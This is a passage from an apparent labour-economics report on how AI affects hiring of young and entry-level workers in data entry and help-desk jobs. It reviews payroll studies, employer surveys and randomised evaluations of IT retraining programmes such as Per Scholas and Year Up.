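Total employment can hide changes among beginners, because an employer that needs fewer people can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such changes in records from ADP, which handles payrolls for US employers. They followed the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared each age group's employment with its level in November 2022.

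Employment at these firms grew by about 6% across all ages, and only slightly less, about 4%, in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

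This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs also fell, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly changed, though the records exclude bonuses and overtime.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Claude in them. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly used it to augment their own work. Theory predicts this pattern if AI is the cause, and it is harder to explain by a general slump in office work.

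The results do not show data entry or help desk work separately. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which updates the payroll figures every month, reports substantial declines in employment among young software developers and young customer service workers. Employment grew among young home health aides, whose occupation has little exposure to AI.

The results for occupations with few graduates are probably the most relevant to keyers. In these occupations, the most exposed jobs declined while the least exposed grew, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience protects workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

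Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment rates among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% whose jobs had no observed exposure. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have shown a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but not a small rise.

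It could also miss young people who never found a first job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. In occupations with no exposure, the rate stayed at about 2%. In the most exposed occupations, it was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. They found no such drop among older workers.

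The 14% is only just statistically significant, and surveys often misrecord job changes. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to study. Still, the survey covers the whole country, and it shows a change in the same direction as the payroll records of one company's clients.

### What else could explain the gap

Jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, many of them for graduates, and other changes also affected these jobs after 2021. Interest rates rose, technology firms that had overhired during the pandemic cut back, and more people worked from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations and describe their findings as early indicators rather than proof of cause.

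The table shows how much less young workers' employment had grown by June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The researchers adjusted each row after the first for a further difference between occupations. If that difference explained the gap, the adjusted figure would be close to zero.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
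| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| Share of job adverts that offer remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and graduates together | 8.0 |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so the timing suggests that higher rates may have contributed to the gap. Adjusting for them makes almost no difference. However, the researchers measured sensitivity to rates with data from before 2020, and the measure mostly reflects industries that produce goods, such as construction, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against this explanation.

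A correction after over-hiring at technology firms probably does not explain the whole gap. Leaving out those firms makes the gap only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it. Over-hiring could still explain part of the fall in computing jobs, including jobs on technology firms' help desks.

**Remote work.** Remote work may make beginners less valuable to employers because nobody sits next to them to teach them. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounts for the decline in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, according to the Stanford lab's summary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and exposure to AI still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. Lambert and Schindler define junior workers by the seniority of their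 role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, so a 40-year-old in a first help-desk job would count as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

**Offshoring.** Employers can usually send a job abroad only if people can do it remotely. Even among jobs that require being on site, such as bank teller and file clerk, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, so offshoring can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison leaves out the jobs that are easiest to move, including much data entry and telephone support. US employment figures don't distinguish between data entry jobs lost to software and those lost to contractors in India.

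Forecasts of offshoring have also been wrong. Anthropic mentions a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were at risk of moving abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

**Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, more than any other single factor. The remaining 9.1 points are only weakly significant, and the 8.0 in the last row are not significant. One interpretation is that something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which is right.

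Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic because people could do many of them from home. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points by the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning exposed jobs to their pre-pandemic relative position by late 2022. The other 17 points came later, so a return to normal does not explain them.

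Other researchers put more weight on what happened before ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Tucker found early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have begun earlier. The immediate fall is a little hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

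The strongest reason for caution may be a comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP payroll records but only 2.2 in the government survey, an estimate consistent with no gap. Large firms and exposed occupations make up more of the ADP sample than of the economy. Some young people these firms did not hire may have found similar jobs at new or smaller companies. The 19% shortfall is therefore not a reliable estimate for all young Americans.

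### Why total employment shows so little

Studies of total employment mostly find no effect of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the Budget Lab at Yale, using the Current Population Survey, found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment. A follow-up that accounted for other differences between occupations reached the same result. Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, found that employment grew in the more exposed sectors.

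These findings are compatible with a real loss of jobs for beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed fifths. An 11% fall in these exposed jobs amounts to less than half a percent of all employment, too little to stand out in a survey of the whole workforce.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares an older way of predicting automation with a newer one. It uses Frey and Osborne's 2017 scores for the risk from computers, which are highest for routine, low-paid jobs, and the newer AI applicability scores that Tomlinson and colleagues calculated from Copilot conversations. Between 2019 and 2024, employment and wages grew in occupations with high AI applicability. Employment did worse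 in occupations with a high or moderate risk score than in those with a low one.

Up to 2024, the older kind of automation was the better guide to which jobs did badly, which fits the long decline of data entry. The comparison is limited because the period includes the pandemic and ends before agents were common in offices. Broady and colleagues also compared whole occupations, so their results would barely show a drop in hiring of beginners.

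### Comparing employers that use AI with those that do not

If AI is why firms hire fewer beginners, the drop should be larger at firms that use it. Two teams have tested this and reached different results, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied American résumés and job adverts and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Adverts for junior posts also listed fewer of the tasks that AI can do, so these firms seem to have changed what junior jobs involve as well as how many there are.

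Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish employment records for several exposed occupations. Their study is the most relevant of these to IT work because the occupations include IT support specialists and office clerks. As in the United States, young workers lost ground in exposed jobs. But the pattern was the same whether or not firms encouraged their staff to use AI. This suggests that something other than firms' own use of AI held back young workers in Denmark, and possibly in the United States too.

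The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured different things. A firm can encourage its clerks to use a chatbot without changing how many it hires, while rebuilding its invoice processing around AI gives it a reason to hire fewer clerks. Employees also use chatbots at firms that never encouraged it, so the two groups of Danish firms are more alike than they look.

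The American comparison has its own weakness, since firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm that wants to cut costs may buy AI and stop hiring beginners at the same time, without the first causing the second. Expectations can also make AI's effect look smaller than it is. A manager who expects an agent to handle tier 1 tickets soon may leave a junior post empty before the company has bought any AI, and that lost job would be counted among the firms that do not use it.

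## What employers report about cuts, hiring and training

Employment records can show that a firm stopped hiring beginners, but not why. Several organisations have therefore asked employers whether AI led them to cut, hire or train staff. Their results differ widely, partly because they surveyed different kinds of firms and asked different questions. Most of these organisations also sell data, advice or training to employers.

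### Cuts and new posts

In late 2025, slightly more firms said that investing in AI had reduced their number of employees over the past 12 months than said it had increased it, according to *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026). The gap was five percentage points, up from zero in 2024, and firms expected it to be two points in 2026. The figures come from a survey of private firms in countries including the US, Germany, India and Japan by the financial data company S&P Global, which employs all three authors. The report gives no sample size.

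A five-point gap between the share of firms cutting jobs and the share adding them could mean that 10% cut and 5% added, or that 30% cut and 25% added. The gap also doesn't show how many jobs were cut or added. For 2026, the share of large firms that expected AI to reduce their staff was 13 points higher than the share that expected it to increase their staff, while slightly more small and medium-sized firms expected an increase than a reduction. Since large firms employ more people each, the effect on jobs may be worse than the overall figure suggests.

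S&P Global also asked which kinds of roles firms had cut or created because of AI. These are the categories closest to IT work, with administration for comparison:

| Roles cut | Share of all cut roles | Roles created | Share of all created roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 23% | AI research and product development | 19% |
| Customer service | 11% | Data analytics and business intelligence | 16% |
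| Research and analysis | 10% | AI software engineering | 12% |
| Data entry | 8% | IT service management | 7% |
| IT and software development | 7% | AI operations and platform administration | 7% |

The two sets of percentages are shares of different totals, so subtracting one from the other would not show whether a kind of work grew or shrank. But 8% is a large share for data entry, since data entry keyers hold fewer than one in a thousand US jobs. Analysis appears in both sets, which fits a shift from routine reports to more technical work. Some of the new posts in IT service management may be for people who set up the software that answers tickets, rather than for help-desk technicians.

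In a separate S&P Global survey of about 1,000 organisations that had invested in AI, 24% named reducing headcount as an objective, and 64% named making processes more efficient. But a more efficient process often needs fewer people, and some managers may prefer to talk about efficiency rather than job cuts.

Firms can also blame AI for cuts that had other causes. A chief executive may find it easier to tell investors about AI than about weak sales. By about September 2026, US employers had cited AI for 116,175 of the job cuts they had announced that year, more than any other reason, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in HCAMag's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*. Those cuts amount to less than 0.1% of US jobs. De Lima and colleagues found that 83% of the 1,200 companies in a global share index had fewer employees in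 January 2026 than a year earlier. They conclude that in many cases other causes probably mattered at least as much as AI.

Survey questions only about cuts produce much higher numbers. The British standards body BSI, which also sells training and certification, surveyed 1,287 business leaders in nine countries. Martins (2026) reports in *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* that 54% said AI was helping to reduce headcount, up from 41% a year earlier. A manager who left one vacancy unfilled could give this answer even if the firm hired more people elsewhere.

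### Will the cuts last?

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were already testing or using AI agents or similar automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, but the published results do not separate cuts due to AI from other cuts. In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, the one IT Brew cited, only 20% had cut human agents because of AI. Most of these leaders had kept their headcount steady while supporting more customers, according to Gartner.

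Among the 350 executives' companies, staff cuts were about as common at those with high returns on automation as at those with modest or negative returns. This suggests that staff cuts don't explain the high returns, although the comparison doesn't account for the size of the cuts.

Gartner (2026) predicted in September that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the people they laid off because of AI, often at a much higher cost. It published no data or method with the forecast. In February it had predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would hire people for similar work under different job titles.

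The February forecast is about companies and the September one is about workers, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose ten companies each lay off 100 people and five of them later rehire 20 each. Half of the companies have then rehired, but they have restored only 10% of the jobs. Even if the September forecast is right, employers will manage without 70% of the people they laid off. Klarna's return to human agents shows that rehiring happens, but not how often. Gartner also advises executives on combining staff with AI, so it has an interest in warning them about hasty cuts.

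### Data entry and help desks in the World Economic Forum's survey

The largest of these surveys is *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), which the World Economic Forum published on 3 December. More than 1,500 employers in 55 economies, with over 24 million workers in total, described the changes they expect between 2027 and 2032.

Pavithran's *Will your job survive the next 5 years?* reports that data entry clerks are on the list of declining roles, along with bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers and customer service workers. Employers in India, which does a lot of office work for foreign companies, expect data entry clerks to be among the roles with the biggest losses, according to The New Indian Express' *Data entry clerks, administrative assistants to see max job losses* (2026). Neither the Forum's summary nor these articles name user-support technicians among the growing or declining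 roles, so the survey offers no clear forecast for help desks.

The Forum and the Bureau of Labor Statistics agree that data entry will shrink, but they disagree about web developers. The employers surveyed by the Forum expect 22% fewer web developers by 2032, while the Bureau projects growth in the United States. The estimates differ partly because the Forum's figures are global and partly because the two organisations use different methods. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), the Forum asks employers how roles will change within their own organisations and combines the answers with estimates of how many people do each job worldwide. For example, if employers expected to lose 10% of a role that 10 million people hold, the estimated loss would be a million jobs.

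The employers in the latest survey have an average of about 16,000 workers. S&P Global found that large firms expect AI to reduce their staff while smaller ones expect slight growth, so applying large employers' answers to all employers may overstate the losses. The Bureau usually waits for convincing evidence before it adjusts a projection for AI, so it could miss a sudden change. Employers react faster, but they also change their minds. In the Forum's 2023 report, they expected moderate growth for graphic designers, but two years later they ranked the job just outside the ten roles they expected to decline fastest.

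The survey's headline figure is a net gain of 89 million jobs by 2032. Little of that gain would come from AI, which employers expect to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million.

### Fewer places to learn the work

In the BSI survey, 49% of business leaders said AI had already reduced entry-level opportunities. This matches the fall in hiring of young workers in the payroll records, though the figure does not measure how many posts disappeared. Fewer entry-level jobs could also leave companies short of senior staff later, because many tier 2 technicians first learned a company's systems by handling simple tickets in tier 1. A help desk that automates those tickets can save money for years before the shortage appears.

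A company that has closed its entry-level jobs could hire experienced technicians from other companies, but this won't work if those companies have closed theirs too. Gartner (2026) predicted in May that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates from 2028, while disrupting millions of careers, and advised employers to rethink how staff gain experience. For example, a company could have beginners diagnose a sample of the tickets its software has already solved and compare their answers with the software's. This would take up paid hours that the automation was supposed to save.

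### Buying tools without training people

Three out of four technology employers are investing in AI and automation, but only 38% plan to upskill staff to meet the need, according to a Hays survey described in *Tech firms are bullish on AI, but aren't putting in the work* (Shepherd, 2026). Half of the employers said that AI, machine learning or data science was the hardest skill to recruit. Hays is a recruitment firm, so it benefits from attention to such shortages. The 38% may leave out informal learning. De Lima and colleagues report that small firms mostly teach AI on the job, sometimes with a short internal course.

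Employers surveyed by the Forum expect 64 of every 100 workers to need training by 2032. They think they could upskill 31 of these in their current jobs and reskill 19 for other jobs in the organisation, but that the other 14 are unlikely to get the training they need. In the 2025 edition, employers expected 59 to need training and thought 11 were unlikely to get it. All these figures are managers' forecasts rather than counts of workers trained.

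Reskilling is harder for people in shrinking jobs because the easiest moves often lead to other shrinking jobs. The Forum found that employers expect 44% of the jobs most similar to declining ones to shrink too. A data entry clerk could learn bookkeeping or bank-teller work fairly quickly, but employers expect those jobs to shrink as well. About six in ten possible moves from a declining job to a growing one lead into a different job family, and growing jobs usually require a wider mix of skills.

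Employers can also gain new skills by replacing staff. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that in the Forum's previous survey, 41% of organisations expected to reduce staff whose skills AI was making obsolete, and 70% planned to hire people with new AI skills. These percentages add up to more than 100, so some organisations must have planned to do both.

### What company programmes publish

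When companies announce training programmes, they report money promised, people enrolled, courses finished or people moved to new jobs. Only the number of people moved shows whether reskilling led to new jobs, and companies publish it least often.

AT&T's programme is the best-known early example. In 2013, the US phone company began preparing its staff for a network that relied more on software and less on cables and switches. It offered short online courses, longer technical certificates from the training company Udacity and an online master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech. Employees studied mostly in their own time and sometimes paid part of the cost. In 2016, AT&T reported that 140,000 employees were learning skills for new roles, and that retrained employees had filled half of its technology management openings in the first five months of that year. The hiring figure is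 unusually useful, but it doesn't show how many of the 140,000 got a new job, and some of those promoted might have moved up without the courses.

Amazon promised $700 million in 2019 to train 100,000 US employees by 2025, and two years later raised this to $1.2 billion for 300,000. The budget per person therefore fell from $7,000 to $4,000. The scheme pays college tuition for hourly workers with at least 90 days at the company. It also includes the Amazon Technical Academy, which trains employees without a technical background as software engineers in about nine months. By September 2021, Amazon counted more than 70,000 participants across its programmes, with someone taking a language class counted the same as someone spending nine months learning to program. Programming now has the highest observed exposure of any occupation, so the jobs the academy trains people for may be less secure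 than they looked when it opened.

Accenture, a consulting company with about 780,000 employees, said in September 2025 that it had trained 550,000 of them in the basics of generative AI. It also said it was letting go employees it did not consider viable to retrain. It did not say how many people had tried to retrain and failed, or how many it had never offered retraining. Training in the basics may not qualify a back-office clerk for the jobs the company is filling.

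In 2024, Cisco and eight other companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed a consortium on AI and IT jobs. It studied 47 IT roles, judged that 92% would change to a moderate or high degree, and recommended training for each. Its members set goals to reach 95 million people over ten years. These goals cover the general public as well as employees, and reaching someone with a free online course is very different from moving a data entry keyer into a help desk job.

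Upskilling can be a much smaller step for people already on a help desk. The A+ certificate, a common qualification for support technicians run by the training company CompTIA, requires two exams and has no formal entry requirements. Its 2025 version added basic questions about AI, including its tendency to invent answers and the risks to data privacy. The exams don't test whether a technician who knows about these risks will notice a wrong answer during a busy shift.

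### Telling employers how much AI can do

*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) used a randomised experiment on German tax-advisory firms to separate the effect of employers' beliefs about AI from everything else that affects their plans, which surveys can't do. The firms' staff include tax clerks, who do the bookkeeping and payroll, and much of this work is data entry.

Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers e-mailed more than 80,000 addresses from the official register of tax advisors and received 1,736 usable responses. The typical firm had nine employees. Respondents first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a machine could do. Three randomly chosen groups then saw their own estimates next to a government research institute's figures, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and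 57% for auditors. One group saw the figures for the two less skilled occupations, another saw those for the two more skilled ones, and the third saw all four. A control group saw only its own estimates.

Nearly everyone had guessed too low by the institute's measure. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points for clerks and 9 for advisors. The researchers then used these shifts to calculate how beliefs affected the firms' plans for the next few years:

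| Plan or expectation | Control group | Effect of the average change in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff to dismiss | 23% | no clear effect |
| New hires as a share of staff | 14% | no clear effect |
| Revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Firms planning further training | 76% | about +5 points |

Learning that machines could do a clerk's whole job did not make employers plan to cut clerks. They expected each clerk to serve more clients, and expected to share little of the extra profit. Brüll and colleagues also matched respondents to online job adverts and found no change in actual vacancies. This is some evidence that firms don't stop hiring merely because they expect AI to take over the work. However, firms that were already regular users of AI planned fewer dismissals and fewer hires, which is similar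 to the pattern in US payroll records.

Tax advice is an unusual business, though, because German law reserves some filings for licensed advisors and fixes many of their fees, so competitors can't easily force a firm to pass on its savings. Clerks were also scarce, with more than three vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023, and a firm that struggles to find clerks has little reason to dismiss them. A call centre with falling prices and many applicants might react differently to the same information. Only about 2% of the e-mailed addresses produced a usable response, and the training results measure plans rather than courses taken.

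### Why employers may train too little

A firm that pays for training may lose the trained worker to a competitor. Whether the training pays for the firm depends on

n × (g − w) > C

where C is the cost of the training, g is the extra value the worker then produces each year, w is the extra pay needed to keep the worker, and n is the number of years the worker stays. Suppose a help-desk course costs $4,000 and raises a clerk's output by $3,000 a year. Other employers value the qualification too, so the firm has to pay $2,000 a year more, and the clerk leaves after three years. The firm gains $3,000 and spends $4,000, so it won't offer the course. Yet the firm and the clerk together would gain $5,000 over the three years, and the clerk could go on using the skills elsewhere.

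The problem is much smaller for skills useful only inside the firm. If the same $4,000 taught the clerk to check entries in the firm's own capture system, competitors would not bid up the clerk's pay, and the firm would keep nearly all of the $9,000. Firms should therefore prefer upskilling workers in their own tools to reskilling them for a new occupation, which is consistent with the 31 and 19 workers in the Forum's forecast. The problem also affects entry-level help desk jobs, because a competitor can hire the technician once the first employer has trained them.

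In a textbook labour market, workers would pay for portable training themselves, for example by accepting lower wages during the course. A keyer with little savings may not be able to afford that. Some employers cover the cost but require workers to repay it if they leave early, which protects the firm but can trap people in bad jobs. Companies such as Amazon also pay for portable skills, and they can profit from doing so when changing jobs is difficult or other employers can't easily tell how good a worker is, because pay then rises by less than output.

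A skills tax credit would have the government pay part of a firm's training costs. In the example above, a 30% credit would lower the firm's cost to $2,800, less than its $3,000 gain, so the firm would offer the course. C. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* that the Learning and Work Institute and the Rigby Foundation want the UK to introduce such a credit. The £80 billion in the headline comes from financial modelling of investment in AI skills and does not show how much additional training a credit would produce.

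The main argument against a credit is that much of the money would go to firms that would have trained their staff anyway. Among the German tax firms, 76% already planned training. If a credit raised that to 81%, as the information did, 76 of every 81 firms claiming the credit would have trained anyway. If each of those 81 firms bought one $4,000 course and the credit covered 30%, the government would spend $97,200 to get five more people trained, or about $19,400 each.

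A government could reduce this waste by subsidising only spending above a firm's usual level, or only courses that lead to a recognised qualification. The first rule would penalise firms that have always trained their staff well, and the second would exclude much of the informal teaching that small firms rely on. Neither rule would help a keyer whose employer has already cut the job.

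## Evaluations of retraining

A tax credit or a company course is worth paying for only if trained workers earn more, or find work more easily, than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what trained workers would have earned without the training, so researchers compare them with similar people who did not take the course. The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the comparison group.

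### Public training for people from exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of US government-funded job training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Most of the trainees had low incomes or had lost their jobs. The records cover about 1.67 million training periods between 2012 and 2023, but most lack details of the trainees' occupations, so the main results come from about 108,000 of these periods.

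The researchers called a trainee's old job highly exposed if it scored above the median on the machine-learning ratings by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. Many trainees from exposed jobs had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), while those from the least exposed jobs had mostly been manual workers, such as movers.

Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with someone who had received only public help with job search. The two had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI, and were similar in age, sex, education and location. The comparison is more believable because the two groups had earned about the same before the programme, although the researchers had not matched them on earnings.

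In the three quarters after the programme, trainees from exposed jobs earned about $1,470 (14%) more per quarter than their matches. (All amounts are in 2010 dollars.) Their gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed jobs. People who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed jobs. That average includes people who went from one exposed job to another, so the gap between training for exposed and unexposed work is probably wider than 29%.

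In this study, an "AI-intensive" job is one that is highly exposed to AI, whether or not it involves building AI. A clerk who trains for another kind of office work could therefore count as training for an AI-intensive job, while one who learns to drive an industrial truck would not.

A revised version of the study, which adds data for 2024, puts the gain for trainees from exposed jobs at about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed jobs, and less to courses that teach skills for working with AI. But employers were also unusually short of staff in those years, and the earlier version suggests that employers value a training certificate more when they have few applicants. The gain might therefore shrink when firms hire few beginners.

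The estimate also leaves out what training costs the worker. Trainees stayed in the programme one or two quarters longer than their matches. Those from exposed jobs had earned roughly $44,000 a year, or $11,000 a quarter. At a gain of $1,470 a quarter, someone who gave up one quarter's pay would need nearly two years to make it up, but the researchers followed earnings for only three quarters. Because caseworkers decided who could train, they may also have picked people who would have done better anyway, for reasons the records do not show.

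### Two trials at Per Scholas

Randomised trials avoid this last problem. The most relevant ones tested Per Scholas, a nonprofit in the Bronx that trains people with low incomes for IT support. Its free course took 15 weeks and prepared students for the A+ certificate. Per Scholas also helped them find jobs, and in the second trial it coached them after they started work.

The first trial, with 443 people, began around 2004. In its second year, people offered a place earned $19,343 on average, compared with $14,680 in the control group, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that rates evidence on social programmes, paid for the long-term follow-up of the second trial.

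That second trial was part of WorkAdvance, which tested the same approach at four training organisations with 2,564 people in total. Between 2011 and 2013, 700 applicants to Per Scholas entered it. Training cost $5,754 per person, or about $8,000 in 2025 dollars. Earnings in the later years were as follows:

| Year after entering the trial | Offered a place | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
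| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | 14% |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | 15% |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | 6% |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | 5% |

The differences in years 9 and 10 are not statistically significant. Over the whole decade, people offered a place earned about $42,000 more than the control group. About $37,500 of that came in the first eight years, so the course paid for itself several times over even if it had no effect after that.

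AI is unlikely to have caused the fading. Participants' tenth year after entering the trial ended between mid-2021 and mid-2023, so most of the fading came before ChatGPT. The control group's earnings rose by 20% between years 8 and 10, so its members may have been catching up. The fading could also be chance, because people's earnings spread out over time, which makes average differences harder to measure.

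The other three WorkAdvance organisations trained people for environmental clean-up, transport, manufacturing and health care. Kanengiser and Schaberg (2022) report in *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* that none of the three had a statistically significant effect on average earnings in year 7. Two did raise the share of people earning at least $40,000. A new training provider may therefore not match the good results at Per Scholas, even if it uses the same model.

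### Year Up

Year Up has stronger long-term results, at a much higher cost. It gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of training in IT or financial services, followed by a six-month internship. Its trial covered 2,544 people in eight urban areas. In the seventh year, those offered a place earned $8,251 (30%) more than the control group, and the gain showed no sign of fading. The programme costs about $28,290 per person, but employers pay 59% of that in exchange for the interns, according to Arnold Ventures.

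Fein and Dastrup (2022) calculate in *Benefits That Last* that each dollar spent on Year Up had returned $2.46 to society after seven years. Everyone in the trial was young, so this does not show that a longer course would suit a 50-year-old data entry keyer. Few older workers could live for a year on the program's stipend, typically $150 a week during training and $220 during the internship.

### Why the training raised pay

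*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examines the causes of these gains. In the second and third years of WorkAdvance, people offered a place at Per Scholas earned $4,877 a year more than the control group, or 31% more. They worked in only 11% more quarters, so most of the gain must have come from better-paid jobs. About 60% worked in IT two years after entering the trial, compared with 18% of the control group. User support was their most common IT job, followed by network and systems administration.

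Per Scholas may have produced gains partly because it pays for training in portable skills, such as those tested for the A+ certificate, which employers have little reason to teach. It may also have been quick to notice which skills employers wanted. That is probably not the main reason, though, because the gains lasted about eight years, and they should have faded once other people learned the same skills.

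Katz and colleagues also considered whether the coaching and help with job search would have worked without the course. Two of the other WorkAdvance organisations at first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them, but found the results disappointing and largely gave up the practice. People who joined later, when nearly everyone trained first, seem to have gained more, but the difference could be due to chance.

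Pay in the chosen industry also matters. One of the four organisations trained people for jobs such as pest control and removing hazardous materials. Many of them got such jobs, but those industries paid about the same as the ones where the organisation's other participants worked, and the programme had almost no effect on earnings.

A trial of this kind cannot show whether trainees took jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which people given job-search help took jobs from others in weak labour markets but not in strong ones. If AI reduces help-desk openings, more of each trainee's gain may come at other applicants' expense.

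### How selection flatters a programme

Per Scholas screens its applicants. In the first trial, they needed a high school diploma and tenth-grade English and mathematics. In the second, Per Scholas also looked for people who seemed likely to finish the course but were not so qualified that they could easily find a job without it. Everyone in the trials passed this screening before being randomly assigned to a group, so it cannot explain the difference between the two groups in a trial. However, the results apply only to people who would pass the screening.

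Selection biases results more when a study has no control group. In the first Per Scholas trial, participants had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before the trial began. Those offered a place earned $19,343 in the second year, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the course raised earnings by about $8,500. But the control group's earnings also rose by about $3,850, so 45% of the apparent gain would have happened anyway. People tend to sign up for training when they have just lost a job, and many would soon have found another.

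The same caution applies to Per Scholas's recent figures. Its students earn an average of $20,085 before the course and $54,606 afterwards, according to Fortune (2026), but the course cannot have caused the whole increase. About 85% of students graduate, and 80% of graduates find full-time work within a year, so about 68% of those who start both graduate and find such work. In the WorkAdvance trial, 75% of the control group had a job (full-time or part-time) in the third year, so a high employment rate is weak evidence that a course works.

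### Training for jobs that AI now partly does

The evidence from Per Scholas comes from people who started in entry-level support before language models could answer tickets. If AI halved the number of people who got into IT because of the course, nothing else changed, and the whole earnings gain came from working in IT, the average gain would fall from $4,877 a year to about $2,440. The course would still recover its $5,754 cost in about two and a half years, not counting the pay people lose while they train. Katz and colleagues think some of the gain had other sources, so it might fall by less. But if help-desk pay fell as well, the gain could fall by more.

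NPower, a nonprofit that trains young adults and veterans, covers 52 entry-level technology jobs in *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026). Help-desk associate, data analyst and clinical data entry operator are among the most exposed to AI, and field service technician and desktop engineer are among the least. NPower also held discussions with employers in November 2025. It concluded that they were hiring experienced people and contractors while they waited to see which jobs would change, and were not yet replacing junior workers with AI.

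NPower now builds its courses around skills that AI makes more productive and skills that need a person, such as physical repair. It recommends that apprenticeships drop the skills AI can handle almost on its own, or teach apprentices to supervise the AI instead. NPower still trains people for IT support, which it describes as a consistent way into the industry, with salaries of $51,000 to $69,000.

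Per Scholas has kept its traditional courses and added AI to all of them. Students begin with tools such as ChatGPT and learn to question the output, according to Per Scholas' *Preparing for the AI Era*. Future data-centre technicians learn to use AI to predict equipment failures. In January 2026, it also started a course for its graduates on developing AI products (Per Scholas, 2026). It is unclear how much people learn from practising with an AI tool, since the consultants in the BCG experiment who used ChatGPT learned no more than those who did not.

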